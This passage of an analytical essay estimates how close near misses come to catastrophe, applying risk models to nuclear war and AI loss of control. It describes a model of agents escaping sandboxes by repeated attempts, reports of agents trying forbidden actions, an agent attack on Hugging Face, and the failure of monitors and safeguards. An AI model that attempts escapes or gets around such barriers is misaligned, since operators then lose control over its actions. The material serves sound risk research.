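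A more recent count is just as uninformative. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Two of them, both losses of outside power, made up about 65 per cent of the total risk. On average, those two each carried nearly 70 times as much risk as one of the others. A reader could learn more from those two events than from an accurate headline about 74 close calls.

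People who discuss AI or nuclear war often have only a count. They might know that there have been ten close calls in ten years and that all ended harmlessly. There is a standard way to turn this into a probability. It requires a prior, which is a view about how likely disaster was before anyone looked at the cases. The simplest is a uniform prior, which treats every possible chance of disaster per close call, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n harmless calls, the chance that the next one ends in disaster is:

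1 / (n + 2)

With ten harmless calls, that is 1/12. At one call a year, the risk is about 8 per cent a year.

Suppose a historian opens a new archive and finds that there were really 40 close calls in those ten years. The formula gives a risk of 1/42 for each, and at four a year the annual risk is just under 10 per cent. The number of known close calls has quadrupled, but the annual risk has hardly changed. The extra cases mean that close calls are more frequent but also more often harmless, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

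A different prior gives a completely different answer. The uniform prior starts from an even chance that the very first close call ends in disaster, which is absurdly high for most things that people call close calls. Someone who knew the barriers well might start from 1 in 1,000. If she held that view as firmly as if she had already watched 998 harmless calls, the results would be:

| Starting view | After 10 harmless calls in 10 years | After 40 harmless calls in 10 years |
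|---|---|---|
| Every chance equally likely | 1/12 per call, about 8% a year | 1/42 per call, just under 10% a year |
| Firmly about 1 in 1,000 | 1/1,010 per call, about 0.1% a year | 1/1,040 per call, about 0.4% a year |

The archive raises her estimate of the risk by a factor of nearly four. But she and her colleague with the uniform prior still disagree by a factor of about 25 after 40 close calls, and by much more after ten. They could settle much more of the disagreement by examining the barriers than by looking for a forty-first case. If the disaster would kill everyone, nobody could ever have recorded a close call that ended badly, which makes a run of harmless ones even harder to interpret.

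### Estimates for nuclear war

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford best known for his work on cryptography, tried to do better than a count in a 2008 article called *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence*. He considered one route to nuclear war, through a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, and split it into steps. He counted three events in 50 years that might have set off such a crisis, which is 6 per cent a year. One of the three actually did so. He then put the chance that a crisis of this kind leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 0.1 and 0.5, and the chance that such use leads to full-scale war at between 0.1 and 0.5 as well:

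low estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002 a year

high estimate: 0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005 a year

The high estimate is 25 times the low one. All of that range comes from the last two steps, for which Hellman had no cases to count and used his judgement. The first two steps are less certain than they look, because they rest on three events, and another researcher might have found one or six.

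Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler studied another route to nuclear war in 2013, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. They combined a fault tree with public information about warning systems and past incidents. Their range for the yearly risk was even wider, with the top more than a hundred times the bottom. They had some evidence about how often false alarms occur, but it was difficult to estimate how often a leader would launch missiles in response, because no leader has ever done so.

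Ranges this wide are still useful. Even Hellman's low figure would be an alarming risk to run for a century, and it gives governments a reason to work on the steps that contribute most to it. But these ranges can't settle whether a particular night in 1962 or 1983 came close to ending civilisation. That would require knowing the probability of each later step on that night, given the officers involved and their orders.

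### A model for agents that break out

Counting is also a poor guide to AI agents, which may make hundreds of attempts at a task in a single run. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, borrowed a method from medical statistics to deal with this. In his model, each attempt has one of four results. The agent finishes the task by approved means, stops safely and perhaps asks for help, escapes its limits, or carries on to another attempt. An escape means any action that has an effect outside what the operator approved. The chance of escape on one attempt, which he calls the escape hazard, is:

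e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds, and b is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. Halving either one halves the hazard. Better training mostly lowers a, and better isolation mostly lowers b.

Counting attempts separately from successes shows how often an agent tries to escape, which an ordinary escape rate conceals. Bouke cites a study in which an agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. Barriers stopped the other 20 attempts, so someone who saw only the 3 successes might wrongly think the agent was well behaved. On a badly sealed computer, the same agent would probably escape in most runs.

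The hazard then builds up with the number of attempts. If the chances stay constant, and h is the chance that an attempt ends the run in any way, the chance of an escape within K attempts is:

(e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

In Bouke's example, one agent has a 1 per cent chance of finishing and a 1 per cent chance of escaping on each attempt. Its probability of escaping is 0.092 within ten attempts and about 0.43 within 100. Another agent has a 10 per cent chance of each, and its probability of escaping within ten attempts is 0.446. With unlimited attempts, both would escape half the time. A low escape rate in a short test may therefore mean only that the tester stopped early.

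The model also implies that impossible tasks are dangerous, because an agent that can't finish, never gives up and faces no monitor that would shut it down will eventually escape at any hazard above zero. The July test gave agents impossible tasks and a lot of time. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's published figures that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' message board.

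Large numbers of agents add to the risk. If each of 1,200 independent agents had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping, the chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70

The July agents shared what they found, so they were not independent. Bouke thinks that sharing probably changes the hazards themselves, and proposes an experiment to measure how much.

He then checked whether anyone had published the data that the model needs. He found 22 incident reports and 102 safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent's environment had let it do something out of bounds, and 19 involved an open route from a supposedly closed environment to the internet or another network. But nobody can calculate a or b from the reports, because they describe the attempt that succeeded and leave out how many came before it and how many the barriers blocked.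 Nine of the reports also leave unclear whether the agent could have done its task by approved means.

The evaluations ought to be better, since researchers design them in advance. Only 23 of the 102 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and 79 did not separate agents that had run out of attempts from agents that had failed. Researchers released step-by-step records for only 26, and no evaluation recorded everything needed to estimate the whole model.

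In one incident, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command failed because of a set-up mistake. The agent tried seven more times to give up. A report that gave only the outcome would make it look as stubborn as an agent that had never tried to stop.

Bouke designed the audit around his own model, so it was almost bound to find gaps. Some of the reports were also hard to classify. When a second person independently judged whether each incident's task had been possible, the two raters agreed only 55 per cent of the time, mostly because one drew a conclusion where the other put "unknown". Neither problem undermines the main finding, because outsiders cannot estimate how good a company's barriers are if it does not publish the number of blocked attempts.

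Even a complete record would give only the probability of an escape. Bouke's definition of an escape includes an agent uploading a file to a public website without permission, which falls far short of an unrecoverable catastrophe. His model could supply the first branch of an event tree for AI, but someone would still have to supply the others.

### When the calculation is wrong

Every figure so far assumes that whoever calculated it made no serious mistake. When the result is very small, that assumption can matter more than anything in the calculation. Ord and colleagues separate the two sources of risk with a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

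P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 per cent. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

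A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though a mistake can kill a patient. An argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or its model leaves out something important, even if the arithmetic is correct.

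The weak point of the formula is the 1 per cent. A flaw in an argument that a disaster won't happen doesn't make the disaster likely. In their example, Ord and colleagues put the risk at only one in a thousand if the argument is flawed, which lowers the total to about one in a million. Both figures are guesses, and the answer depends almost completely on them. The formula is better for showing that one in a billion is too confident than for producing a replacement. A second, independent argument would help more, since both would have to be wrong.

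The correction hardly matters for larger risks. If there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the NRC's analysts made a serious error in the Davis-Besse study, allowing for it would barely change their figure of 6 in 1,000. The correction does matter for claims that AI could not possibly have caused a catastrophe on some occasion, because such a claim amounts to a probability of zero.

Physicists made a different mistake when trying to reassure people about a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Two groups of physicists reasoned that collisions involving cosmic rays (fast particles from space) should already have made such specks. Yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years, and stars are not turning into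 strange matter at any noticeable rate. From this they calculated upper limits on the risk. One group's main limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

Kent pointed out that this sounds safer than it is. With six billion people alive at the time, a risk of that size would mean 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, would allow 60,000 expected deaths. No laboratory would get permission for an experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that, to match the standards for radiation, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

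The group with the lower limit had also claimed that the collider could run safely for 500 million years, or 50 million ten-year runs. Its limit did not rule out a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, which would mean about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth at some point in that time. The other group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the group, it withdrew the reassurance and said that it was not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

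An upper limit is the largest risk that the evidence cannot exclude. The true risk may be far lower or zero, so the limit doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. Physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against killer strangelets convincing, and the second group said it relied on those. It would therefore be wrong to claim in hindsight that the collider put 120 lives at risk. Similarly, if an AI company can't rule out a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, it hasn't found that the chance was that high.

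### Why AI is harder than a reactor

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, considered event trees and step-by-step probabilities for AI agents that work inside the companies that build them, and decided against both. There is no agreed list of the steps by which people might lose control of AI. There have been no catastrophic cases to learn from, and tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are still too crude to supply the missing probabilities. An event tree also needs a clear starting event, such as a power cut, but people might lose control gradually without one.

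Reactors change slowly, so an analyst can estimate how often a diesel generator fails to start from decades of tests on similar machines. AI companies replace their leading models within months, and a new model may get past a barrier that stopped every earlier one. A thousand failed attempts to break out of a sandbox in spring are therefore weak evidence about a more capable agent in autumn. Unlike a faulty pump, agents also look for ways around an obstacle, as the July agents did when OpenAI closed one of their routes.

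Linked failures are probably more common too, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses, and a company may use a similar model to monitor them. Carlucci and colleagues add that safeguards can lose their independence through ordinary work, without anything breaking. For example, reviewers may come to trust the automatic checks and look less carefully, so two barriers become one. It is also unclear who operates some barriers. In the public documents they studied, Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as responsible for pausing or restricting a system. The companies may well have such people, but an outsider can't estimate how often a decision will fail without knowing who makes it.

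The remaining difficulty is the routes that nobody has thought of, a problem the NRC also had. Sattison reports that for 1990 it identified 28 precursors and another 53 events that looked potentially serious but were impractical to analyse or came with too little information. The law required nuclear plants to report their failures, and government inspectors worked at every site, whereas AI companies have mostly chosen for themselves what to publish.

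An incomplete tree can still put an upper limit on the risk. If every barrier on a route must fail for disaster to happen, the chance of disaster by that route can't be higher than the chance that the strongest barrier fails once the others have failed. For the July attack, that barrier was AI's dependence on the people who run its power stations and repair its chip factories. An analyst who puts the chance that those agents could have managed without people below 1 in 100,000 can conclude that the chance they would have replaced humanity by that route was also below 1 in 100,000, regardless of the uncertainty about sandboxes and monitors.

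She should then allow for a mistake in her own reasoning. Using the same guesses as before, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and a 1 per cent risk if there is one, she would add another 1 in 100,000. Routes that don't require AI to outlive people, such as an agent that helps somebody release a virus, would need separate trees. If those added nothing, her total would be at most 2 in 100,000. With eight billion people alive, that is still up to 160,000 expected deaths, so it would not justify running the test again with the same safeguards. But 2 in 100,000 is 300 times smaller than the chance the NRC calculated for Davis-Besse, and few people would say that an event with so small a chance of ending human life nearly did so.

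## Why only survivors can count near misses

Many people who hear that AI nearly ended human life will answer that everyone is still here, so the danger can't have been very great. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight imagines someone who has juggled chainsaws every weekend for a few months without an accident, and says that it must be perfectly safe. A friend replies that if he had died, he wouldn't be here to say so. Dynomight thinks her reply is reasonable, but mainly as a point about how little evidence he has. There were strong reasons to think chainsaws were dangerous before the juggler began, and a few months without an accident don't outweigh them.

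Suppose, with invented numbers, that the friend is 95 per cent sure that each weekend carries a 1 in 50 chance of death, and otherwise thinks the hobby harmless. If it is dangerous, he had about a 78 per cent chance of surviving 12 weekends. Once he has survived them, the probability that it is dangerous is:

0.95 × 0.78 / (0.95 × 0.78 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94

She has hardly changed her mind. If he is still alive after 200 weekends, the same calculation gives about 0.25, and she should start to think he was right. Survival is evidence of safety, but only a lot of it can outweigh a strong reason for fear. Dynomight similarly argues that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower anyone's estimate of the yearly risk.

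But if the juggler had died, his friend would have been there to learn that she was right, whereas nobody would have been left to learn anything if humanity had died out. The post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives a popular version of this argument before criticising it. Humanity could have blown itself up in the 1960s in 99 per cent of possible worlds, and anyone asking about it today would still live in one of the others. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, make the general point that observers can only find that their own species has survived so far.

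### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) turned this worry into a formula. ("Anthropic" here means related to the existence of observers, not the AI company.) Its example is an eruption like that of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Toba's eruption may have cut the human population to about 1,000, although *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) calls this idea speculative.

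Let P be the chance that such an eruption happens in a given period, and Q the chance that observers survive it. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption. On the other 500, observers survive in 50 cases and die out in 450. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which only 50 have an eruption in their past:

50 / 550 ≈ 0.09

In general, the share of survivors who find the event in their past is:

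PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

A survivor who treats that share as the chance of an eruption will estimate 0.09 when the true chance was 0.5, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. Deadlier events produce larger errors. If Q is zero, no survivor ever finds such an event in the past, however common it is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone. They call the hidden part of the past the anthropic shadow.

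For example, geologists will never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because humans would not exist if one had struck. Astronomers can avoid this problem by counting the asteroids still in space. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided it for disasters that destroy whole planets by considering when Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had destroyed much of the universe. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to suggest that these disasters strike any one place less than about once in a billion years.

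The same worry applies to the argument that a particle collider must be safe because cosmic rays have not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Ćirković and colleagues say this survival is no reassurance about the most extreme disasters, which would leave no observers anywhere nearby.

### Do near misses escape the shadow?

The list of near misses is not quite complete, even though a near miss leaves people alive to record it, because the formula also applies to close calls. Let P now be the chance of a close call in a given year, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. The worlds that had the most close calls are mostly gone, so if P and Q are both 0.5, survivors will find close calls in only a third of their years, when the true rate was one in two.

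But if Q is 0.99, survivors miss at most one close call in a hundred. So the shadow seriously distorts a list of near misses only if each had a large chance of killing everyone. Someone who thinks a typical nuclear alert carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction has no reason to think selection has hidden many others.

In *Observer selection effects*, Sandberg built a simple model of this for nuclear war. International tension is equally likely to rise or fall at each step, and at the highest level a war may leave no observers. People in the surviving worlds see more steps towards peace in their history than the true odds would produce. They would underestimate the risk of war if they took this history as typical.

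The distortion is weaker for recent events. A crisis from fifty years ago has had decades to lead to something worse, so in many of the worlds where it happened, no one is left to study it. A crisis that began last month has had little time to do that. Under Sandberg's model, people in December 2026 therefore have less reason to distrust the record of that year's AI incidents than the record of the early Cold War.

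### Hidden danger or strong barriers?

*How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020) describes how people who work on existential risk draw opposite conclusions from a record of many nuclear near misses and no catastrophe. One camp, which Buck favours, concludes that humans can't be trusted with very dangerous technology. The other points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war, or set one off by accident, since 1945. Buck's camp tends to put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 40 to 80 per cent, and the other camp at 1 to 10 per cent.

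Buck accepts that he would have lost a bet that someone would fire a nuclear weapon. But he might have given a 30 per cent chance that nobody would, so the loss should not embarrass him much. He thinks the optimists would have given many of the reckless things governments later did only about a 5 per cent chance. A commenter who largely shares the opposing view replies that the lack of really bad failures suggests that some "filter" prevents them, even if nobody knows what it is.

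The anthropic shadow applies only to disasters that leave almost nobody alive. For those, a believer in it could say that there is no filter, and that most worlds with so many close calls have blown up. The commenter notes that no man-made disaster has killed 10 per cent of humanity (the Second World War killed about 2 per cent), even though a disaster of that size would leave 90 per cent of people alive to remember it. *Nuclear war anthropics* makes a similar point. If the near misses had often come very close to war, there should be many possible histories in which bombs destroyed the superpowers and people elsewhere survived, and a typical observer might expect to live in one of those.

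*Anthropic Arguments and MAD* suggests how to measure the effect. Selection hides a war roughly in proportion to the population it removes. Suppose a war in the 1960s would have left 2 billion people alive today instead of about 8 billion. If half of all worlds had that war, one person in five would live in a world where it had happened. So most of the absence of nuclear war since 1945 needs another explanation, such as strong barriers or ordinary luck.

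The argument is weaker if a danger is all or nothing, as Yudkowsky expects AI to be, because the absence of middle-sized disasters would then be weak evidence about the largest one. But in the AI incidents of 2026, the agents' dependence on human workers was a strong barrier that people can examine directly, so they don't have to guess at an unknown filter.

### The case against a correction

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that survivors should not correct their estimates. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) starts from the principle that people should believe whatever their whole evidence supports, regardless of whether they could easily have had different evidence. Toby Crisford had already concluded in *Against Anthropic Shadow* that the simple estimate was probably acceptable, but he admitted that, with so many clever people believing in the shadow, he might be missing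 something.

Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. A woman who fishes a pond using a net with six-inch holes learns nothing about its small fish from catching only large ones. Thomas replies that this depends on where she got the net. If the maker designed it to catch every fish in that pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, humanity's survival is evidence about the dangers it has faced.

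In his main example, Jack lives on Earth, where a fatal eruption could have prevented his birth. Jill lives safely on Mars and knows everything about Earth's history. She would exist whether or not people on Earth had died out, so no selection effect distorts her view. She can reasonably take Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack has the same records and understands volcanoes equally well. The main thing he knows that she doesn't is "I am Jack", and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about how often eruptions happen.

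An example shows why the factor of 5.5 is wrong. Suppose Jack's ancestors lived through 11 periods with one eruption, Q is 0.1, and Jack is choosing between P = 1/2 and P = 1/11. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is (1 − P + PQ)^11, or about 0.0014 if P is 1/2 and 0.39 if P is 1/11.

| Evidence | Value of P it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | 1/11 | About 280 to 1 |
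| There was only one eruption, given that people survived | 1/2 | About 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | About 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors tend to see too few eruptions. But if eruptions were as common as P = 1/2, there would rarely be any survivors after 11 periods. Once Jack counts both facts, the evidence favours the observed frequency over P = 1/2 by 72 to 1. He would get the same result from a coin that landed heads once in 11 tosses, with nobody's life at stake.

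This concerns the risk on Jack's own planet. When the blogger Scott Alexander asked about other planets in an online discussion of Thomas's paper, a commenter called Trammell agreed that Earth's long survival is no reason to think other planets are hospitable. Ćirković's 2007 paper was mostly about that question, so part of its argument is unaffected.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the existence of observers is evidence or something to be assumed from the start. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper about parallel histories in quantum physics, says that this is the point in dispute and that its own argument depends on the answer. Thomas seems to be right about Earth's own risks, because his opponents would have to explain why Jack and Jill should draw different conclusions about volcanoes from the same facts.

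### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Much of the remaining disagreement is about two rules:

- **Self-sampling assumption:** reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist.
- **Self-indication assumption:** reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed.

The self-indication assumption favours theories on which more observers exist, because such theories give a person more chances to be one of them. The self-sampling assumption doesn't, but using it requires deciding who counts as an observer, which philosophers call choosing a reference class.

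Imagine that the world is either safe, with a 10 per cent risk of extinction at the end of its first century, or dangerous, with a 50 per cent risk, and that both are equally likely beforehand. A woman finds herself alive in the second century. If she treats survival like any other evidence, the probability that her world is dangerous is:

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.36

If the shadow hides everything, survival tells her nothing and the answer stays at 0.5. In the discussion, which Rose (2024) opened under the paper's own title, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Trammell worked out what the two rules imply for a world with one planet. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, did the same for two planets that are either both safe or both dangerous. Extending their method to a large number of planets gives the last two rows:

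| Rule | Chance that the world is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Self-indication, any number of planets | 36% |
| Self-sampling from both centuries, one planet | 36% |
| Self-sampling from both centuries, two planets | 39% |
| Self-sampling from both centuries, very many planets | 41% |
| Self-sampling from the second century only, very many planets | 50% |

The full shadow appears only in the last row. Everyone in that reference class lives in the second century, so the woman learns nothing from finding that she does too. That reference class is an odd choice because it ignores the most relevant thing she knows about her world. Trammell thinks nobody has argued for the rule the shadow would need, and Finnveden considers self-sampling unreasonable, especially with a narrow reference class.

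### A danger only a few years old

Long survival is strong evidence about old dangers. Thomas discusses a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who used the 200,000-year history of *Homo sapiens* to estimate natural extinction risk. That history supports a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million about a million times more strongly than a yearly risk of 7 in 100,000. But it provides almost no evidence about AI, which did not exist for nearly all of that time.

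Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that AI has been capable enough to worry about for three years. Someone begins with even odds between no risk of extinction and a risk of 10 per cent a year. In the risky case, humanity had a 73 per cent chance of surviving three years. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, the probability of the risky case falls to:

0.73 / (0.73 + 1) ≈ 0.42

If survival is not evidence, the probability stays at 0.50. For risks of this size, the dispute about the anthropic shadow therefore changes the answer by only eight percentage points. It matters more if the supposed risk was 50 per cent a year, because the ordinary view would then lower the probability to 0.11. "We are still here" is therefore a weak reply to the period version of the claim, mainly because three years is a short time.

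An extreme hidden danger might also leave a trace that survivors could notice. Sandberg describes a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which physicists can never switch on a new accelerator. A fuse blows or a janitor trips over a cable every time, because in every world where the machine worked, it destroyed everyone. Suppose an accelerator had a 1 per cent chance of breaking down before anyone could use it, and a 99 per cent chance of ending the world if switched on. In about half of the surviving worlds, people would be alive because it broke down. The Large Hadron Collider had a few early faults, including a power cut caused by a bird, but it then ran for years. Sandberg expects that a very dangerous machine would have had far more faults.

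The AI equivalent would be a long series of unrelated accidents that each happened to stop a dangerous system just in time. The unexplained halt of many of OpenAI's agents on 12 July was only one interruption, and Hugging Face's lockout of the rest is not mysterious.

The choice between self-indication and self-sampling matters less for disasters that leave most people alive. One commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?* supposed that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. If competent, it has a 70 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves 5 per cent of people alive, and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If incompetent, it has a 10 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. Given that no disaster has happened, self-indication makes competence 87.5 per cent likely. Self-sampling only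 from people alive now makes it 52 per cent likely, barely above the initial 50 per cent. But if the middle-sized disaster would leave 90 per cent alive, the same self-sampling rule gives about 69 per cent. Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow should therefore learn something from the fact that no AI system has yet killed millions of people.

Some writers also apply anthropic shadow to the future. *Anthropic shadow geopolitics* predicts that a catastrophe short of extinction will strike by the early 2030s and delay powerful AI by years or decades, though it acknowledges that this use of the idea is philosophically disputed. *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* draws a more sensible conclusion, that people whose existence depended on good luck have no reason to expect more.

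## Bias, interests and independent investigation

Knowing how a story ended makes that ending look more likely, so even someone who has allowed for every selection effect can misjudge a near miss. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. He listed four possible results and asked how likely each had been, judging only by the account. Students who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 per cent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it about 57 per cent. He told three more groups that one of the other results had happened, a different one for each group, and each group rated the result it was told as more likely than the uninformed students did. In a later experiment he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but they still could not ignore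 it.

Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so hindsight makes the danger look smaller than it was. People who read about the July attack already know that Hugging Face locked the agents out, so they are likely to feel that the agents were bound to be stopped.

People also judge decision-makers partly by the result. In experiments published in 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. In one version the patient lived and in another he died. Participants rated the doctor's decision more highly when the patient lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions. When asked, most participants agreed that the result should not matter.

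In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near misses. They asked participants, including NASA staff and students, to rate a fictional manager building an unmanned spacecraft. The manager was short of time, so he skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a fault that ruined the mission. In the near-miss version, the same fault occurred, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

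A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that a near miss can also make people more careful. It used several scenarios, including a hurricane approaching a house and an oil company drilling in deep water. People who saw an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions the next time. They took more precautions when the description drew attention to how easily the harm could have occurred, because they then saw the escape as a disaster that almost happened.

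A journalist could truthfully report that Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the agents in the July attack, or that one agent could have deleted running machines but chose not to. Both statements describe the same attack, so a reader whose estimate of the danger depends on which one they read is responding to the wording.

A harmless incident is sometimes evidence of a strong barrier, so people can be right to relax after an escape, and the experiments don't show otherwise. The researchers decided how dangerous each situation was, so they could tell when a participant had relaxed too much. That is harder to judge for AI, because nobody knows the odds.

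### Harmless faults on the space shuttle

NASA lost two space shuttles after its managers had grown used to warning signs. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several flights before 1986, hot gas damaged O-rings it should never have reached, but each crew came home safely. On the cold morning of 28 January 1986, a joint failed completely and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

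The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, noticed that officials had credited the shuttle's O-rings with a safety factor of three. They reasoned that, in tests, a ring had to be cut three times as deep as the gas had burned before it failed. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to burn at all, so any burning meant that something was happening that nobody understood. He compared the officials' reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is "little comfort for the next".

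The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the normalisation of deviance. The managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and each decision to accept a little more damage looked reasonable compared with the previous one. Vaughan did not think they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

It happened again with foam insulation, which broke off the shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80 per cent of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster without serious consequences, and NASA kept flying. The following January a piece hit Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people.

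The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* recounts a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki site in spring 2026, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and that it resembled behaviour the company had already reported. The second reason is worrying, because NASA accepted burned O-rings before the Challenger disaster partly on the grounds that they resembled damage from earlier flights.

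Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, expect the same wherever people use AI for routine work. They argue that each satisfactory result makes people rely on a system a little more, while severe failures are too rare to correct that reliance. They present no new measurements, but their argument fits the shuttle's history well.

Hindsight affects the shuttle cases too. People remember the two faults that killed crews, but NASA also accepted many others that never caused an accident. So if an AI company has tolerated some odd behaviour, that does not prove a disaster was close. It matters more whether anyone at the company can explain why the behaviour did no harm.

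### "I was almost right"

Experts may also misjudge whether something nearly happened because their theories depend on the answer. In a 1998 paper subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right", Philip Tetlock reported two studies of professional observers of world politics. In the first, they tended to reject the claim that something almost happened when it threatened a theory they believed. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. In the second, experts whose forecasts had failed tended to accept that the outcome they predicted had almost happened. An expert who had predicted that hardliners would keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that they nearly regained it in the coup attempt of August 1991. Both tendencies were stronger among experts who liked simple, settled explanations.

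These reactions aren't always irrational. An expert who holds a well-supported theory should demand good evidence before accepting that history nearly contradicted it. But the same expert should demand equally good evidence before accepting that a failed forecast nearly came true.

People can protect their existing views about AI by how they describe the events of July. A pessimist who expected a catastrophe by now can say that July was nearly it, while a sceptic who thinks that AI systems are ordinary software can call it an ordinary security failure. Both sides did see their views confirmed. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that the investigators' findings were even more "exactly what has been predicted" than he had thought possible. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate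 (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the United Nations panel had treated a failure of corporate oversight as a failure of the model. They feared that talk of losing control would distract from making companies liable.

The two readings are compatible, since a careless company can train a misaligned agent. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepted part of the critics' case. The immediate lesson, according to its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is that people at the companies overlooked basic cybersecurity, though the panel considered the agents' misaligned goals the more serious concern.

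Neither reading shows how close the attack came to catastrophe. A reader can guard against Tetlock's two defences by writing down, before the next incident, what would count as a near miss and what would count as evidence of safety.

### Who gains from a near miss

Critics have long accused AI companies of marketing through fear, since claims that a product might end the world can make it more attractive to buyers. When OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 language model in February 2019, citing possible misuse, some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. The company released the full model nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

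The same companies have reasons to play incidents down, because a frightening report can bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. The Business Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after others had made them public. If OpenAI always wanted to frighten people, it would have announced these incidents itself.

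Investors are in a similar position. Zvi mentions in *AI #195* that Anthropic's shares were going on sale to the public on the same day as a protest at the company. A buyer of those shares might be pleased to hear that Anthropic's models are powerful enough to be dangerous, but not that a court might order the company to stop building them. Opponents of a slowdown have money at stake too. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need, argued for continued rapid development.

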